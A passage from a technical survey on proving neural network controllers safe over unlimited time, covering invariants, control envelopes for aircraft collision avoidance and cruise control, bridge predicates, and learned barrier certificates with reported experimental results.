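| Cruise control, observation error up to 0.05 | 5 of 22 | 226 | 337 | 124 s |
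| Cart-pole, steps of 0.001 s | 4 of 6 | 27 | 18 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.02 s | 3 of 6 | 100 | 125 | 174 s |

Rectangles are enough for the ball because neither its height nor its velocity grows without limit. The proofs took less than a minute, while the proven shield for a similar ball took 41 hours to compute. The comparison is rough because the two models differ, but a gap makes sense. Computing a shield requires working out the consequences of every action in every cell, whereas this method follows a single policy from a small start region, here heights of 7 to 10 metres. Unlike a shield, these proofs do not carry over to a policy that has had further training.

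An agent without a proof may still be safe. Its sets might have been too coarse, or the 300 seconds might have run out. The method also doesn't search for an actual run that ends in a crash.

This matters most for the fall from 20 proofs to 5 under observation error, which is at most 5 centimetres in the gap and 0.05 metres a second in the speed. The results show only that this method can prove a small fraction of the agents safe in five minutes. They do not establish Bacci and colleagues' stronger conclusion that only a small fraction remain safe with this error. When the network is close to switching between braking and accelerating, a small error makes both actions possible. The sets then split and spread more at each step, which makes a proof harder even for an agent that would never crash.

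The published start region for the cruise agents can't be right, probably because of a misprint. It allows a gap of 30 metres with ego driving at 36 m/s, 8 m/s faster than the lead car. Even under full braking, at 1 m/s², ego needs 8 seconds to match the lead car's speed. The gap would shrink by 32 metres in that time, so the cars would crash. No sound method could prove any agent safe from that state, which leaves some doubt about which start states the 20 proofs cover.

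The proofs also treat positions, speeds and the network's internal values as real numbers. A computer rounds these values, as the Patriot's clock did, and the proofs cover that rounding only if the model's disturbances are large enough to include it.

### The 1,000-step test

Bacci and colleagues tested their cruise agents before trying to verify them, with the random exploration used in training switched off. An agent trained on the simple reward had to average 1,000 points. Each step is worth one point and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so the agent had to complete every test episode without a crash. An agent trained on the complex reward had to average at least −20, a threshold found by trial and error, but meeting it does not by itself rule out crashes.

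The survival test checks an agent over 100 seconds of driving from a sample of start states, while a proof covers every start state in the region, every permitted observation error and all later times. The sets for cruise control closed after 467 steps on average, or about 47 seconds of driving, which is less than half the length of a test episode.

Training normally continued until an agent reached the required score, so the success rate of 20 out of 22 applies to agents that already drove well, not to trained networks in general. On this problem, most agents that had learned to survive 100 seconds had learned a policy that stays safe forever, which is not obvious from their training.

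### Larger networks and more variables

Since 2021, speed and automation have improved more than the size of the networks that people can prove safe forever. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed-integer methods as limited to relatively shallow networks of ReLU-like neurons. The α,β-CROWN verifier encloses every nonlinear operation between two linear bounds, rather than encoding each neuron exactly, and passes these bounds through the network. If the result is too loose, it splits the input region into smaller ones and tries again, processing tens of thousands of regions in parallel on a graphics processor.

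Most closed-loop tools use this speed to check safety over finite horizons. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) join T copies of the network and the dynamics into one large computation, which preserves the relations between variables from one step to the next. But T is fixed in advance, so a successful check shows safety only for T steps. The network in their cruise-control benchmark has five layers of 20 neurons, fewer neurons in total than the network of Bacci and colleagues. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) surveys such tools and finds that their guarantees usually cover only bounded horizons and that their performance degrades rapidly as systems or horizons grow.

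The benchmarks are also small. Those in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) have up to six state variables, and one only requires a cart to stay in its safe region for a specified time. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the limit for reachability analysis with network verifiers at hundreds of neurons, while the motion planners it considers have millions. It leaves the planner unverified and has a small, verified controller follow the planner's proposals.

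A few researchers have continued to work on proofs that hold for unlimited time. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, look for an invariant box directly, without following sets from the start states. In continuous time a system can leave a box only through one of its faces, so it is enough to show that the motion never points outward on any face. They demonstrate this on a leader-follower system with eight variables, more than any system in the 2021 experiments. Ordinary boxes often fail for the same reason that rectangles fail for the two cars, so the method also allows boxes slanted by a linear change of coordinates.

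Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, use a second neural network to find the coordinates. This network is invertible, so every point in the new coordinates corresponds to exactly one state. They train it until a fixed cube in the new coordinates appears to map into itself, then use α,β-CROWN to prove that every state in the cube is still in the cube one step later. If the proof succeeds, a system that starts in the corresponding curved region of the original coordinates never leaves it. The controllers are fixed beforehand, as in Bacci and colleagues' work.

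| System | Variables | Neurons in the controller | Controllers with a proven set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 128 | 20 of 20 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 128 | 20 of 20 |
| Planar aircraft | 6 | 24 | 5 of 5 |

Song and colleagues tested a leading method that normally adjusts the controller and the proof together. When they kept the controllers fixed, it found no set for any of the 45.

The success rates look better than those of 2021, but they are for an easier problem. The proofs establish only one of the three conditions for an invariant, that no step leads out of the set. The set did not have to contain any specified start states, and Song and colleagues leave the user to check that it contains no unsafe states. For cart-pole this check might often fail. If the variables are in the benchmark's usual order, the median set includes pole angles up to about 18 degrees either side of upright,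 well past the 12-degree limit. The model also has no disturbances.

The aircraft sets are so small that few start states would fit in them. Their volume is at most 0.025% of the region that experts asked for, yet they span more than half of its width in most directions, so they must be very thin and slanted. The cruise-control problem is also easier than its six variables make it sound, since the proof depends on little more than the gap and ego's speed. When all six variables of a system matter, finding a suitable set is still the hard part, so other researchers supply the invariant in advance or train a second network to represent it.

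## Aircraft collision avoidance with separate proofs for the physics and the network

Bacci and colleagues followed sets of states through the network and the dynamics together, and had to find the invariant as they went. For many machines, engineers already know an invariant from proving an ordinary controller safe on the same machine. They can then split the safety proof into two smaller ones. A physics proof shows that any controller that obeys a stated rule keeps the system in the invariant, and a network check shows that the network obeys the rule in every state of the invariant.

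### A car in a crosswind

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* has an example small enough to work through by hand. A car drives along a straight road, and the wind pushes it sideways. At each step the wind speed changes by at most 1, and a sensor measures the car's distance from the middle of the road with an error of at most 0.25. A neural network receives the latest reading x and the previous reading y, and outputs a change u in the car's sideways velocity. The car must stay within 3 units of the middle.

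The rule is that |u + 2x − y| must be less than 1.25 whenever both readings, x and y, are between −3.25 and 3.25. To see why this is enough, let p be the car's true position and q its position one step earlier. With no steering and no change in the wind, the car would move as far in the next step as in the last one, to 2p − q. The steering adds u, and the wind adds at most 1 in either direction. Using x and y in place of p and q changes the result by at most 0.75. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 units from the middle, and the next reading is between −3.25 and 3.25, so the same argument applies to the following step.

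This completes the physics proof, which covers every controller that obeys the rule. The network check only has to determine whether any pair of readings between −3.25 and 3.25 makes the network break the rule. If no pair does, the car stays on the road forever. An ordinary network verifier can do this check because it doesn't involve the wind, the road or time.

In general, let X be a set of safe states that contains the start states, π the policy, and R the set of state-action pairs that the rule allows. The two parts are:

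- Physics proof: if s ∈ X and (s, a) ∈ R, then Next(s, a) ⊆ X.
- Network check: if s ∈ X, then (s, π(s)) ∈ R.

Together, the physics and network proofs show that Next(s, π(s)) ⊆ X for every s in X, so X is an invariant of the closed loop. R plays the same role as a shield's list of allowed actions, but the network proof establishes in advance that the network never picks a forbidden one. After retraining, only the network proof has to be repeated.

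### Control envelopes

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, apply this idea to machines that move continuously between decisions. Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a logic for proving statements about programs that can contain differential equations. Such a program can set a variable to a given or an arbitrary value, test a condition, follow a differential equation for a while, choose between alternatives, or repeat a part any number of times. The formula [α]P means that P is true after every possible run of the program α. Safety forever then has the form

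Init → [(control; plant)*] Safe

where "plant" is the physical system. The star stands for any number of repetitions, so the formula covers runs of every length. The differential equation in the plant may stop at any moment up to the next decision, so the formula also covers the time between decisions. To prove it, the user supplies an invariant, and a theorem prover called KeYmaera X checks the three conditions from the first section.

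The control part can be a *control envelope*, a program that leaves choices open and so describes many policies at once. A proof about the envelope applies to every policy it describes.

Teuber and colleagues illustrate this with cruise control. Let d be the gap to the car in front and c the speed at which the gap is closing. Full braking lowers c by B every second, and the controller decides at least every T seconds. A car that brakes fully needs a distance of c²/2B to stop closing the gap, so the invariant is

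d > 0 and 2Bd ≥ c²

The envelope always allows full braking, which keeps 2Bd − c² constant. It allows the car to hold its speed if the gap will still be long enough after T seconds, meaning 2B(d − cT) > c². For other accelerations, it applies a similar test to the gap and closing speed after T seconds and requires that the cars do not touch during that time.

Suppose B is 5 m/s², T is 0.1 seconds and the gap is closing at 10 m/s, so the car needs 10 metres to brake. At a gap of 11.5 metres, it may hold its speed, because 10.5 metres will remain. It may not accelerate at 5 m/s², because that would leave a gap of about 10.5 metres at a closing speed of 10.5 m/s, and the car would then need about 11 metres to brake. A network can choose among the permitted accelerations to serve other aims, such as a smooth ride.

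### From the envelope to a query about the network

The ModelPlex method converts the envelope into the rule R, a formula about the current state and the chosen action. Teuber and colleagues then use a network verifier to search for a state in the invariant where the network's action breaks the rule. They prove that if no such state exists, the closed loop with the network is safe for unlimited time.

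The proof represents the network as a dL program with exactly the same behavior. In every state of the invariant, the envelope allows every action this program can take. By induction on the number of decisions, every run with the network is also a possible run with the envelope, and all runs with the envelope are safe.

The difficulty is that the cruise-control rule contains c², while most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues' algorithm, Mosaic, works around this for ReLU networks:

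1. It encloses each curved boundary between straight pieces.
2. It cuts the space of inputs into regions in which the question is linear, and runs an existing verifier on each.
3. Around each violation that the verifier reports, it finds a region where no neuron switches between active and inactive. There the network is just a linear function plus a constant. Mosaic puts this function into the original curved conditions and uses an exact solver to decide whether the violation is real.

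The straight pieces can cause false alarms, but the exact solver removes them. A failed check therefore produces an actual state in the invariant where the network breaks the rule, whereas a failed check with the over-approximations in earlier sections was ambiguous. The way Mosaic divides the space also reduces the number of queries. For one aircraft network, it needed about 19,000, while simply expanding the conditions could have produced up to 39 trillion. In the worst case, however, the running time still doubles with every added neuron.

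### Eight networks for avoiding collisions

The main test is a neural version of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system that the FAA is developing. If another aircraft, called the intruder, comes too close, the system advises the pilot to climb, to descend, or to avoid one of the two. It aims to prevent near mid-air collisions without alerting pilots more than necessary. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

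Earlier researchers had trained a separate network for each previous advisory, because a pilot who is already climbing needs different advice from one who is descending. Each network has six layers of 45 neurons and chooses among nine advisories. Another group had already proved an envelope and an invariant for this problem in dL, so Teuber and colleagues could reuse the physics proof.

The checks covered eight networks, with the intruder in level flight. They included height differences of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second for the pilot's own aircraft, and times of 6 to 40 seconds before the aircraft meet.

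| Previous advice | Result | Total time | Unsafe regions | First one found after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | passed | 21 min | none | |
| Do not descend | passed | 17 min | none | |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | failed | 5.5 h | 49,428 | 2 min |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | failed | 5.2 h | 34,658 | 5 min |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 or more | failed | 4.1 h | 5,360 | 58 min |
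| Strengthen climb to 1,500 or more | failed | 4.9 h | 11,323 | 22 min |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 or more | failed | 3.7 h | 5,259 | 83 min |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 or more | failed | 4.5 h | 7,846 | 32 min |

The long times are for listing every unsafe region, which takes more work than a yes-or-no answer. The number of regions does not show how much of the space is unsafe, because regions differ in size. Breaking the rule does not always lead to a collision, but for each of the six failing networks the researchers show an encounter in which it does. In one, the pilot is climbing on the system's advice when the network advises a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute. Six seconds later, the aircraft have a near mid-air collision that better advice would have avoided.

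The combined system is safe forever only if every network it can switch to passes, so starting with one of the two that passed is not enough. If the "do not climb" network advises a climb, the next decision comes from another network, which may be one of the six that failed. The analysis also ignores "clear of conflict" advice, as the earlier dL proof did, so it would not catch a network that gives the all-clear too early. When the intruder was climbing or descending, a less thorough search found counterexamples for the two passing networks as well.

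### Policies that did well in simulation

Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship round obstacles in gusty wind. After 1.4 million training steps, it flew for 30,000 steps without a crash, so they expected it to be safe or almost safe. Verification showed that it could take unsafe actions in large parts of the input space, and confirmed 72 regions with real violations. The simulator drew each gust at random and almost never produced the sequences of gusts needed for these failures, but the invariant has to hold for every permitted sequence.

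*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) reports a similar result for cars. It proves an envelope for a car following another on a motorway and checks networks trained in a widely used simulator. The first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs when the car in front made an emergency stop. Cars in the simulator rarely brake hard, so the network had not learned to allow for it.

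They trained a second, smaller network in traffic where emergency stops were common. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, yet the verifier found 11,059 regions where it broke the rule. Simulations started from sample states in these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 when the car in front braked hard. The two results are compatible because a failure rate as high as about 3 in 1,000 could still produce 1,000 runs without a crash, and the verifier finds starting states that random sampling rarely picks.

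The physics assumed in the proof can also differ from the simulator's. In the simulator's default setting, the "brake" action lowers a target speed by one notch, so a car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 speeds up to 15 when it "brakes". Prebet and colleagues had to change this setting before their proof applied. Even then, some simulated cars crashed under full braking, which their proof rules out. These crashes happened because the simulator calculated positions in coarse time steps, and they disappeared with finer steps.

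A network that fails the check may still be usable. Prebet and colleagues' first network had no crashes in 1,000 runs with emergency stops when a shield enforced the rule. Counterexamples can also guide further training. Teuber and colleagues had a 256-neuron cruise-control network that took unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs. They retrained it twice, starting about 13% of the runs in the unsafe regions. The retrained network passed the check everywhere except at gaps below 0.08, where an emergency brake can take over.

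That check took about two minutes. For comparison, four closed-loop tools were given a region containing 0.009% of the states. Only one succeeded, and it took 12 minutes to prove safety for a tenth of a second. The tools were solving a harder problem, since they were not given an invariant. The example is also not very realistic. If its units are metres and seconds, the cars can brake at 100 m/s², about ten times gravitational acceleration.

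### Bridge predicates

An envelope comes from the physics, before any analysis of the network. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) instead requires only a candidate invariant X, and its algorithm derives the rule from the network.

The undivided check is that if s is in X and the network picks a = π(s), every possible next state s′ is in X. Zhou and Tripakis divide it with a *bridge predicate*, a condition B(s, a) on the state and the action:

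- If s ∈ X and a = π(s), then B(s, a) is true.
- If B(s, a) is true and s′ ∈ Next(s, a), then s′ ∈ X.

A network verifier checks the condition without s′, and a general-purpose solver checks the condition without π. If both conditions hold, so does the undivided check. Conversely, if X is an invariant, a suitable bridge always exists, because B can be "s ∈ X and a = π(s)". That choice is useless in practice because the solver would again have to handle the whole network, so the aim is to find a simpler bridge.

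The bridge has to constrain the state as well as the action. Suppose a counter s must stay between 0 and 3. An action a of 1 resets it to 0, and an action of −1 raises it by one. The network outputs −1 in states 0, 1 and 2 and outputs 1 in state 3, so the counter is safe. If the bridge constrains only the action, the strongest condition the network satisfies is "a is 1 or −1", which allows −1 in state 3 and so lets the counter reach 4. The bridge "a is −1 and s is at most 2, or a is 1 and s is 3" works because it rules out that case.

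The algorithm starts with all of X as one box. The network verifier computes bounds on the network's outputs for states in the box. The solver then checks whether every state in the box, combined with every output within the bounds, leads back into X. If so, the box and its bounds become part of the bridge. If every combination leads out of X, the candidate is not an invariant. Otherwise, the algorithm cuts the box in half along each dimension and repeats these steps on each piece.

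For example, let x lie between 0.25 and 0.95, let the next state be x + 0.1a, and let the network's output a fall steadily from 1 to −1 as x rises. Over the whole interval, the bounds on a are −1 and 1, so the bounds on the next state are 0.15 and 1.05, and the check is inconclusive. On the lower half, from 0.25 to 0.6, a is between 0 and 1, so the next state is between 0.25 and 0.7. On the upper half, a is between −1 and 0, so the next state is between 0.5 and 0.95. Both halves lead back into the original interval, so two boxes are enough.

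Zhou and Tripakis tested this on networks that steer an object through a two-dimensional region, with and without random variation in how far it moves. They used the same rectangle as the candidate invariant every time. For the undivided check, they used Z3, a general-purpose solver, on the network and the movement together, with a one-hour limit.

| Neurons in each of two layers | Undivided, no noise | Split, no noise | Undivided, noise | Split, noise |
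|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52 s | 0.7 s | 40 s | 0.8 s |
| 48 | 410 s | 0.5 s | 3,002 s | 0.4 s |
| 56 | 1,204 s | 0.4 s | over 1 h | 0.5 s |
| 128 | over 1 h | 2.2 s (disproved) | over 1 h | 1.4 s |
| 1,024 | over 1 h | 1.9 s | over 1 h | 5.2 s |

The split method gave an answer for all 18 networks that Zhou and Tripakis tried. It proved the rectangle invariant for 17 of them, including networks with 2,048 neurons, far more than the 128 in Bacci and colleagues' cruise controller. Part of the speed-up probably comes from the tools, since the split method runs a verifier specialised for neural networks on a graphics processor, while Z3 is not designed for neural networks. But Zhou and Tripakis could not express the undivided check in such a verifier, so they needed the split to use one.

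The test problem is also easy because it has only two state variables. Each cut divides a box into four pieces in two dimensions, but would divide it into 64 in six. The algorithm may go on cutting forever, although it never did in these tests.

### What the invariant and the rule cost

Both methods need someone to supply an invariant, and the method of Teuber and colleagues also needs an envelope. Years of earlier work provided these for aircraft and cars, but finding them for a new machine may be most of the work.

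Several researchers are trying to automate this step. *CESAR* (2023) starts from an envelope with blanks and fills in the invariant and the conditions under which each action is safe. For a train that must stop before the end of its track, it always allows braking but allows acceleration only when the train is far enough from the end. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) builds envelopes from zonotopes, a type of symmetrical polytope, and proves them in dL. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) uses a language model to suggest a simple safe strategy, to be translated later into formal constraints. A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof if a theorem prover checks the result.

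A supplied rule can also be stricter than necessary. In a second case study, presented with the crosswind example, a network chooses doses of an antibiotic whose concentration in the patient's blood must never exceed a limit. The rule is that the current concentration plus the peak of the new dose must not exceed the limit. This rule is easy to prove sufficient, but it is too strict because the body removes much of the old drug before the new dose peaks. Suppose the limit is 30, the concentration is 20, and a new dose would by itself peak at 15. The rule forbids this dose because 20 + 15 = 35. With the absorption and elimination rates used in the study, the total would stay below 26, so a network that gave such doses would fail the check without being dangerous.

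Even the most permissive rule can reject a safe network, because the network must satisfy it in every state of the invariant, including states that the closed loop never reaches. The one network for which Zhou and Tripakis disproved their candidate invariant may be an example. Some state in the rectangle leads out of it, but a reachability tool found that the object stays safe for at least 50 steps from its actual start region. A different invariant, perhaps a smaller one that constrains the network in fewer states, might prove that it is safe forever, or the network might fail later.

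Splitting the proof also creates a risk that the two halves do not fit together, because the physics proof and the network check run in different programs, which might use different units or slightly different versions of the rule. Teuber and colleagues joined their halves with a pen-and-paper argument. The Vehicle tool, used for the crosswind and dosing examples, instead translates a single statement of the rule into both a query for the network verifier and an assumption for a theorem prover. Researchers used it to prove the dosing network safe for unlimited time in about 1,200 lines of proof. The theorem prover still accepts the verifier's answer without checking it, so a bug in the verifier could invalidate the result.

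Another way to get an invariant that suits the network is to learn the two together. *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2026) does this with a controller and an invariant polytope, for systems with more than 50 state variables.

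## Learned barrier functions as certificates

The earlier sections described invariants as lists of states or as boxes, polyhedra or ellipsoids. A *barrier certificate* describes an invariant with a function B that assigns a real number to every state. The invariant is the set of states where B is at most zero, and B is positive at every unsafe state. Because B takes real values, a training algorithm can measure how badly B violates a condition and adjust B gradually, so B can be a neural network.

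### Three conditions on a function

For a closed loop that moves in steps, B is a barrier certificate if there is a number λ between 0 and 1 such that:

- B(s) ≤ 0 for every start state s.
- B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
- B(t) ≤ λB(s) whenever B(s) ≤ 0 and t is a possible next state of s.

Let X be the set of states with B ≤ 0. The first condition ensures that X contains every start state, and the second ensures that it contains only safe states. If s is in X, then λB(s) is at most zero, so every next state t has B(t) ≤ 0 and is also in X. So X is an invariant, and by coinduction every run from a start state stays safe forever.

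The converse also holds. Given any invariant X, let B be −1 on X and 1 everywhere else. From a state in X, every next state has B = −1, which is at most −λ, so all three conditions hold. Every safe system therefore has a barrier certificate, but it may be hard to find one that a computer can store and check.

The number λ controls how fast B may rise. If B is −0.5 now and λ is 0.8, B may be at most −0.4 after the next step. Inside X, λ = 0 is the least strict choice because it only requires the next state to be in X. But people often impose the inequality on all safe states, including those where B is positive. For those states, λ = 0 is the strictest choice because it requires the system to enter X in one step, while λ = 0.8 only requires B to shrink by at least a fifth.

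### An example with one variable

Suppose the state is a number x, and the safe set is |x| ≤ 1. The next state is x + u + w, where u is the output of a neural network and w is a disturbance between −0.05 and 0.05. A network verifier has shown that u is within 0.05 of −0.2x for every x in the safe set. This bound is the only fact about the network that the proof uses.

The next state is 0.8x plus two errors of at most 0.05 each, so its absolute value is at most 0.8|x| + 0.1. With B(x) = |x| − 0.5, this gives

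B(next) ≤ 0.8|x| + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.8(|x| − 0.5) = 0.8B(x)

So B is a barrier certificate with λ = 0.8 for any start states with |x| ≤ 0.5. There is no margin, because from x = 0.5 the two errors could bring the system back to exactly 0.5.

The inequality holds on the whole safe set, so it also applies to runs that start outside the interval. If a run starts at x = 1, B starts at 0.5 and is then at most 0.4, 0.32, 0.256 and so on. The system stays safe and gets ever closer to the interval.

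### Motion in continuous time

Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates in 2004 for systems that move continuously. As with the invariant boxes for continuous time, the third condition only has to hold at the boundary of X, where B = 0. If f(x) is the velocity of the state, the condition is

∇B(x) · f(x) ≤ 0 wherever B(x) = 0

At the boundary of X, the gradient ∇B points straight out of X, since that is the direction in which B rises fastest. The condition therefore means that the motion there points inward or along the boundary. In discrete time, the check has to cover all of X, because a single step can jump from deep inside X to a state outside it.

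The gradient must also be nonzero on the boundary, as *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* (Betteti, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2026) requires. For example, if B(x) = x³, then X is the set of all x ≤ 0, and the gradient at 0 is zero. The inequality therefore holds at 0 for any velocity, even if the state is moving right and about to leave X.

Many researchers use the stronger condition that, for some positive α, B rises at a rate of at most −αB throughout X. B may then rise quickly deep inside X, but the limit on its rate shrinks as B approaches zero. Over a short time h, this is roughly the discrete condition with λ = 1 − αh. If the policy is not yet fixed, only one permitted action in each state needs to satisfy the inequality. B is then a *control barrier function*, X is a controlled invariant set, and B can be used in a shield to determine which actions to allow.

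### Looking back over K steps

A candidate B often fails the third condition because a few states with B ≤ 0 lead out of the set, even though no run from a start state ever visits them. A *K-inductive* certificate can tolerate such states. Its conditions are:

- On every run from a start state, the first K states have B ≤ 0.
- Every unsafe state has B > 0.
- If K consecutive states of any run have B ≤ 0, the state after them also has B ≤ 0.

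The first K states of a run from a start state pass, so the next one does too. The most recent K states then guarantee that the following one passes, and so on forever. The first condition alone tests only the first K states, and the third extends the result to all time. With K = 1, these are the conditions for an ordinary certificate with λ = 0.

In the ten-state system with start state 0, the claim "the state is not 9" was true but not inductive, because 8 leads to 9. Let B be 1 on state 9 and −1 on all the others. A run from state 3 visits six permitted states before it reaches 9, the most of any failing run. Any seven consecutive permitted states must therefore be on the cycle, so the next state is permitted too. This makes B a 7-inductive certificate, which can be written down without first finding the set {0, 1, 2}.

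The proof still establishes an ordinary invariant, the set of states from which every run keeps B ≤ 0 for at least K − 1 more steps. In the example, applying F six times to the permitted states gives this set, {0, 1, 2}. A larger K therefore allows a simpler B, but the checker has to analyze K steps at once.

The version in *Verification of Quantum Circuits through Barrier Certificates using a Scenario Approach* (2025) lets B rise by up to ε in a single step, as long as B is no higher after k steps than before them. B must be at least d on unsafe states, where d is greater than kε, so temporary rises can't take the system into an unsafe state.

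### Proposing and checking

The traditional way to find B is to choose a template, such as all polynomials up to a certain degree, and search for suitable coefficients with an optimisation program. This generally works only if the system's equations are polynomial too. A neural network is a more flexible template. To train it, researchers sample states and penalise the network wherever it breaks a condition. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) does this in two phases. The network first learns to separate safe states from unsafe ones, and then the penalty for leaving the set is added. The paper describes the process as "somewhat heuristic".

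A network that satisfies every condition at every sample may still violate one between samples. Suppose we return to the one-variable system, without the verifier's result, and sample x at every multiple of 0.01. The policy's output is −0.2x at all 201 samples but has a narrow spike at x = 0.455, where it reaches 0.6. B(x) = |x| − 0.5 then passes at every sample, but the next state from x = 0.455 is at least 0.455 + 0.6 − 0.05 = 1.005, which is unsafe. More samples make such a spike less likely to be missed, but no finite number can rule it out without knowing more about the functions.

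Researchers therefore pair the learner with a checker that covers the whole state space:

1. The learner trains B on the current samples.
2. The checker looks for any state that breaks a condition.
3. If it proves that there is none, B is a certificate. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the samples and trains again.

This loop is called counterexample-guided synthesis. The learner can use any heuristic, because a bad proposal wastes time but cannot produce a false proof. A counterexample shows that this B is wrong, but the system may still be safe. The loop can also run forever, or stop because the checker can neither prove nor refute the latest B.

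Checking usually takes much longer than training. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2025) cites a case in which computing the certificates took about two minutes, but the solver Z3 had not verified them after six hours. The usual response to failure is a bigger template, which makes the check even harder. Oumer and colleagues instead replace one complicated function with several simple ones. Their certificates are for systems with random disturbances, where B must not rise on average (see the next section).

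### Exact checks for ReLU networks

A ReLU network is linear within each region where the same neurons are active. The boundary B = 0 therefore consists of flat pieces, and B has no gradient where the pieces meet. Some earlier verifiers assigned the ReLU function a derivative at its kink, which is not rigorous. Another was rigorous but had to examine every combination of regions that meet at a point on the boundary, up to 2ᵐ − 1 combinations for m regions.

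*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proves that checking each flat piece separately is enough. Under mild conditions on B, the set is invariant exactly when the motion never points outward on any piece, including its edges. A failed check therefore shows that the set is not invariant, so the method can also disprove a certificate.

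To find the pieces, the algorithm takes a state with B above zero and one with B below zero, and repeatedly halves the line between them until it locates the boundary. It then moves from each piece to its neighbours until it finds no new ones. This finds the whole boundary if it is connected. The same pieces help check the other two conditions. For example, if the start region is connected, contains one state inside X and never touches the boundary, it lies entirely inside X.

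Ren and colleagues tried the method on 24 trained networks and got a definite answer for all of them:

| System | Variables | Networks | Proved | Disproved | Time per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 4 s to 13 min |
| Complex | 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 s to 5.5 h |
| Linear4d | 4 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 8 s to 6.3 h |
| Decay | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 min to 8.6 h |

The earlier rigorous method verified only five of the 24, all for the two-variable system. It gave no answer or ran out of memory on the other 19.

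Seven of the 24 networks were not valid certificates, so trusting a trained B is risky. Each of the seven was one of the two largest networks of its depth for its system, so extra neurons did not make training more reliable. The times also rise steeply with the number of variables, and the network that took 8.6 hours has only 24 neurons.

### Faster checks with linear bounds

Vertovec and colleagues give up exactness for speed. Like α,β-CROWN, their method uses linear bounds and splits any region where the bounds are too loose. The regions are simplices, the counterparts of triangles in any number of dimensions. The third condition contains the product of the gradient of B and the system's velocity, so the method needs linear bounds on B, on both factors and on their product. It then only has to compare linear functions, which is easy.

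On each simplex, the bounds may prove that every state satisfies the conditions or that some state violates them, which gives the learner a counterexample. If they prove neither, the method cuts the simplex in half along its longest edge.

The method certified all six test networks, for systems with two to four variables, on the entire state space. The fastest check took 1.7 seconds, and the slowest, with about three million simplices, took 36 minutes. A network with 512 neurons took 145 seconds. The solver dReal needed 635 and 1,820 seconds for two networks that the new method checked in 1.7 and 5.8 seconds. dReal ran out of time on two others, and there was no dReal result for the remaining two, whose systems have control inputs. The tests ran on a consumer graphics card with 6 GB of memory.

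The check covers only a bounded box of states, and its conditions do not prevent the system from leaving that box. In the cart-pole benchmark, the safe set limits the cart's position, but only the box limits the pole's angle, to 30 degrees. If the pole tips further, the system is in a state where B was not checked.

In both sets of experiments, the neural network is the certificate, and the system is a short formula with no disturbance. To certify a learned policy, the checker has to handle two networks at once, the certificate and the policy. The method of Vertovec and colleagues can do this in principle, because it can also compute linear bounds for a network in the dynamics. The one-variable example avoids the problem by replacing the policy with a simple bound on its output, much like the split proofs in the previous section.

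Betteti and colleagues avoid a separate check by building the barrier into a learned model of the system. The model has an energy function, which friction lowers and only outside inputs can raise. The states around an energy minimum with energy below some level form a region. At each point on the region's boundary, friction removes energy at some rate d, and an input of size r adds energy at a rate of at most a·r. The input cannot push the state out if r is at most d/a at every boundary point, so the region can withstand inputs up to the smallest value of d/a on the boundary. This guarantee applies to the model. A later section discusses how far such guarantees carry over to the real machine and how to repair a certificate after deployment.

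### Systems that preserve order

Most of the methods so far struggle with more than a few variables. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, November 2026) certified a system with 13,659 variables. Its method works for *monotone* systems, in which raising the state or the disturbance never lowers any variable of the next state. The order here is on states, not on sets as in the first section, and one state is below another if none of its variables is larger. Road traffic is an example of a monotone system, because extra cars on one stretch of road now can't reduce the number of cars on any stretch a moment later.

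The method also requires every state above an unsafe state to be unsafe. This is natural when "unsafe" means too much of something, such as too many cars or too high a drug concentration.

Under these two assumptions, Alavi and colleagues prove that the system is safe exactly when it has a monotone barrier certificate, meaning that B never falls when the state rises. A certificate implies safety by the usual argument. Conversely, suppose the system is safe, and let X be the set of all states that lie below some reachable state. If x lies below a reachable state y, then under any disturbance the next state of x lies below the next state of y. The next state of y is also reachable, so the next state of x is in X. X contains no unsafe state, because the reachable state above it would also be unsafe. X is therefore an invariant, and the function that is −1 on X and 1 elsewhere is a monotone barrier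 certificate.

Checking a monotone B requires only finitely many calculations. Divide the state space into boxes. Each box has a lowest corner l, where every variable has its smallest value, and a highest corner h. For K = 1 the checks are:

- B(h) ≤ 0 for every box that contains start states.
- B(l) > 0 for every box that contains unsafe states.
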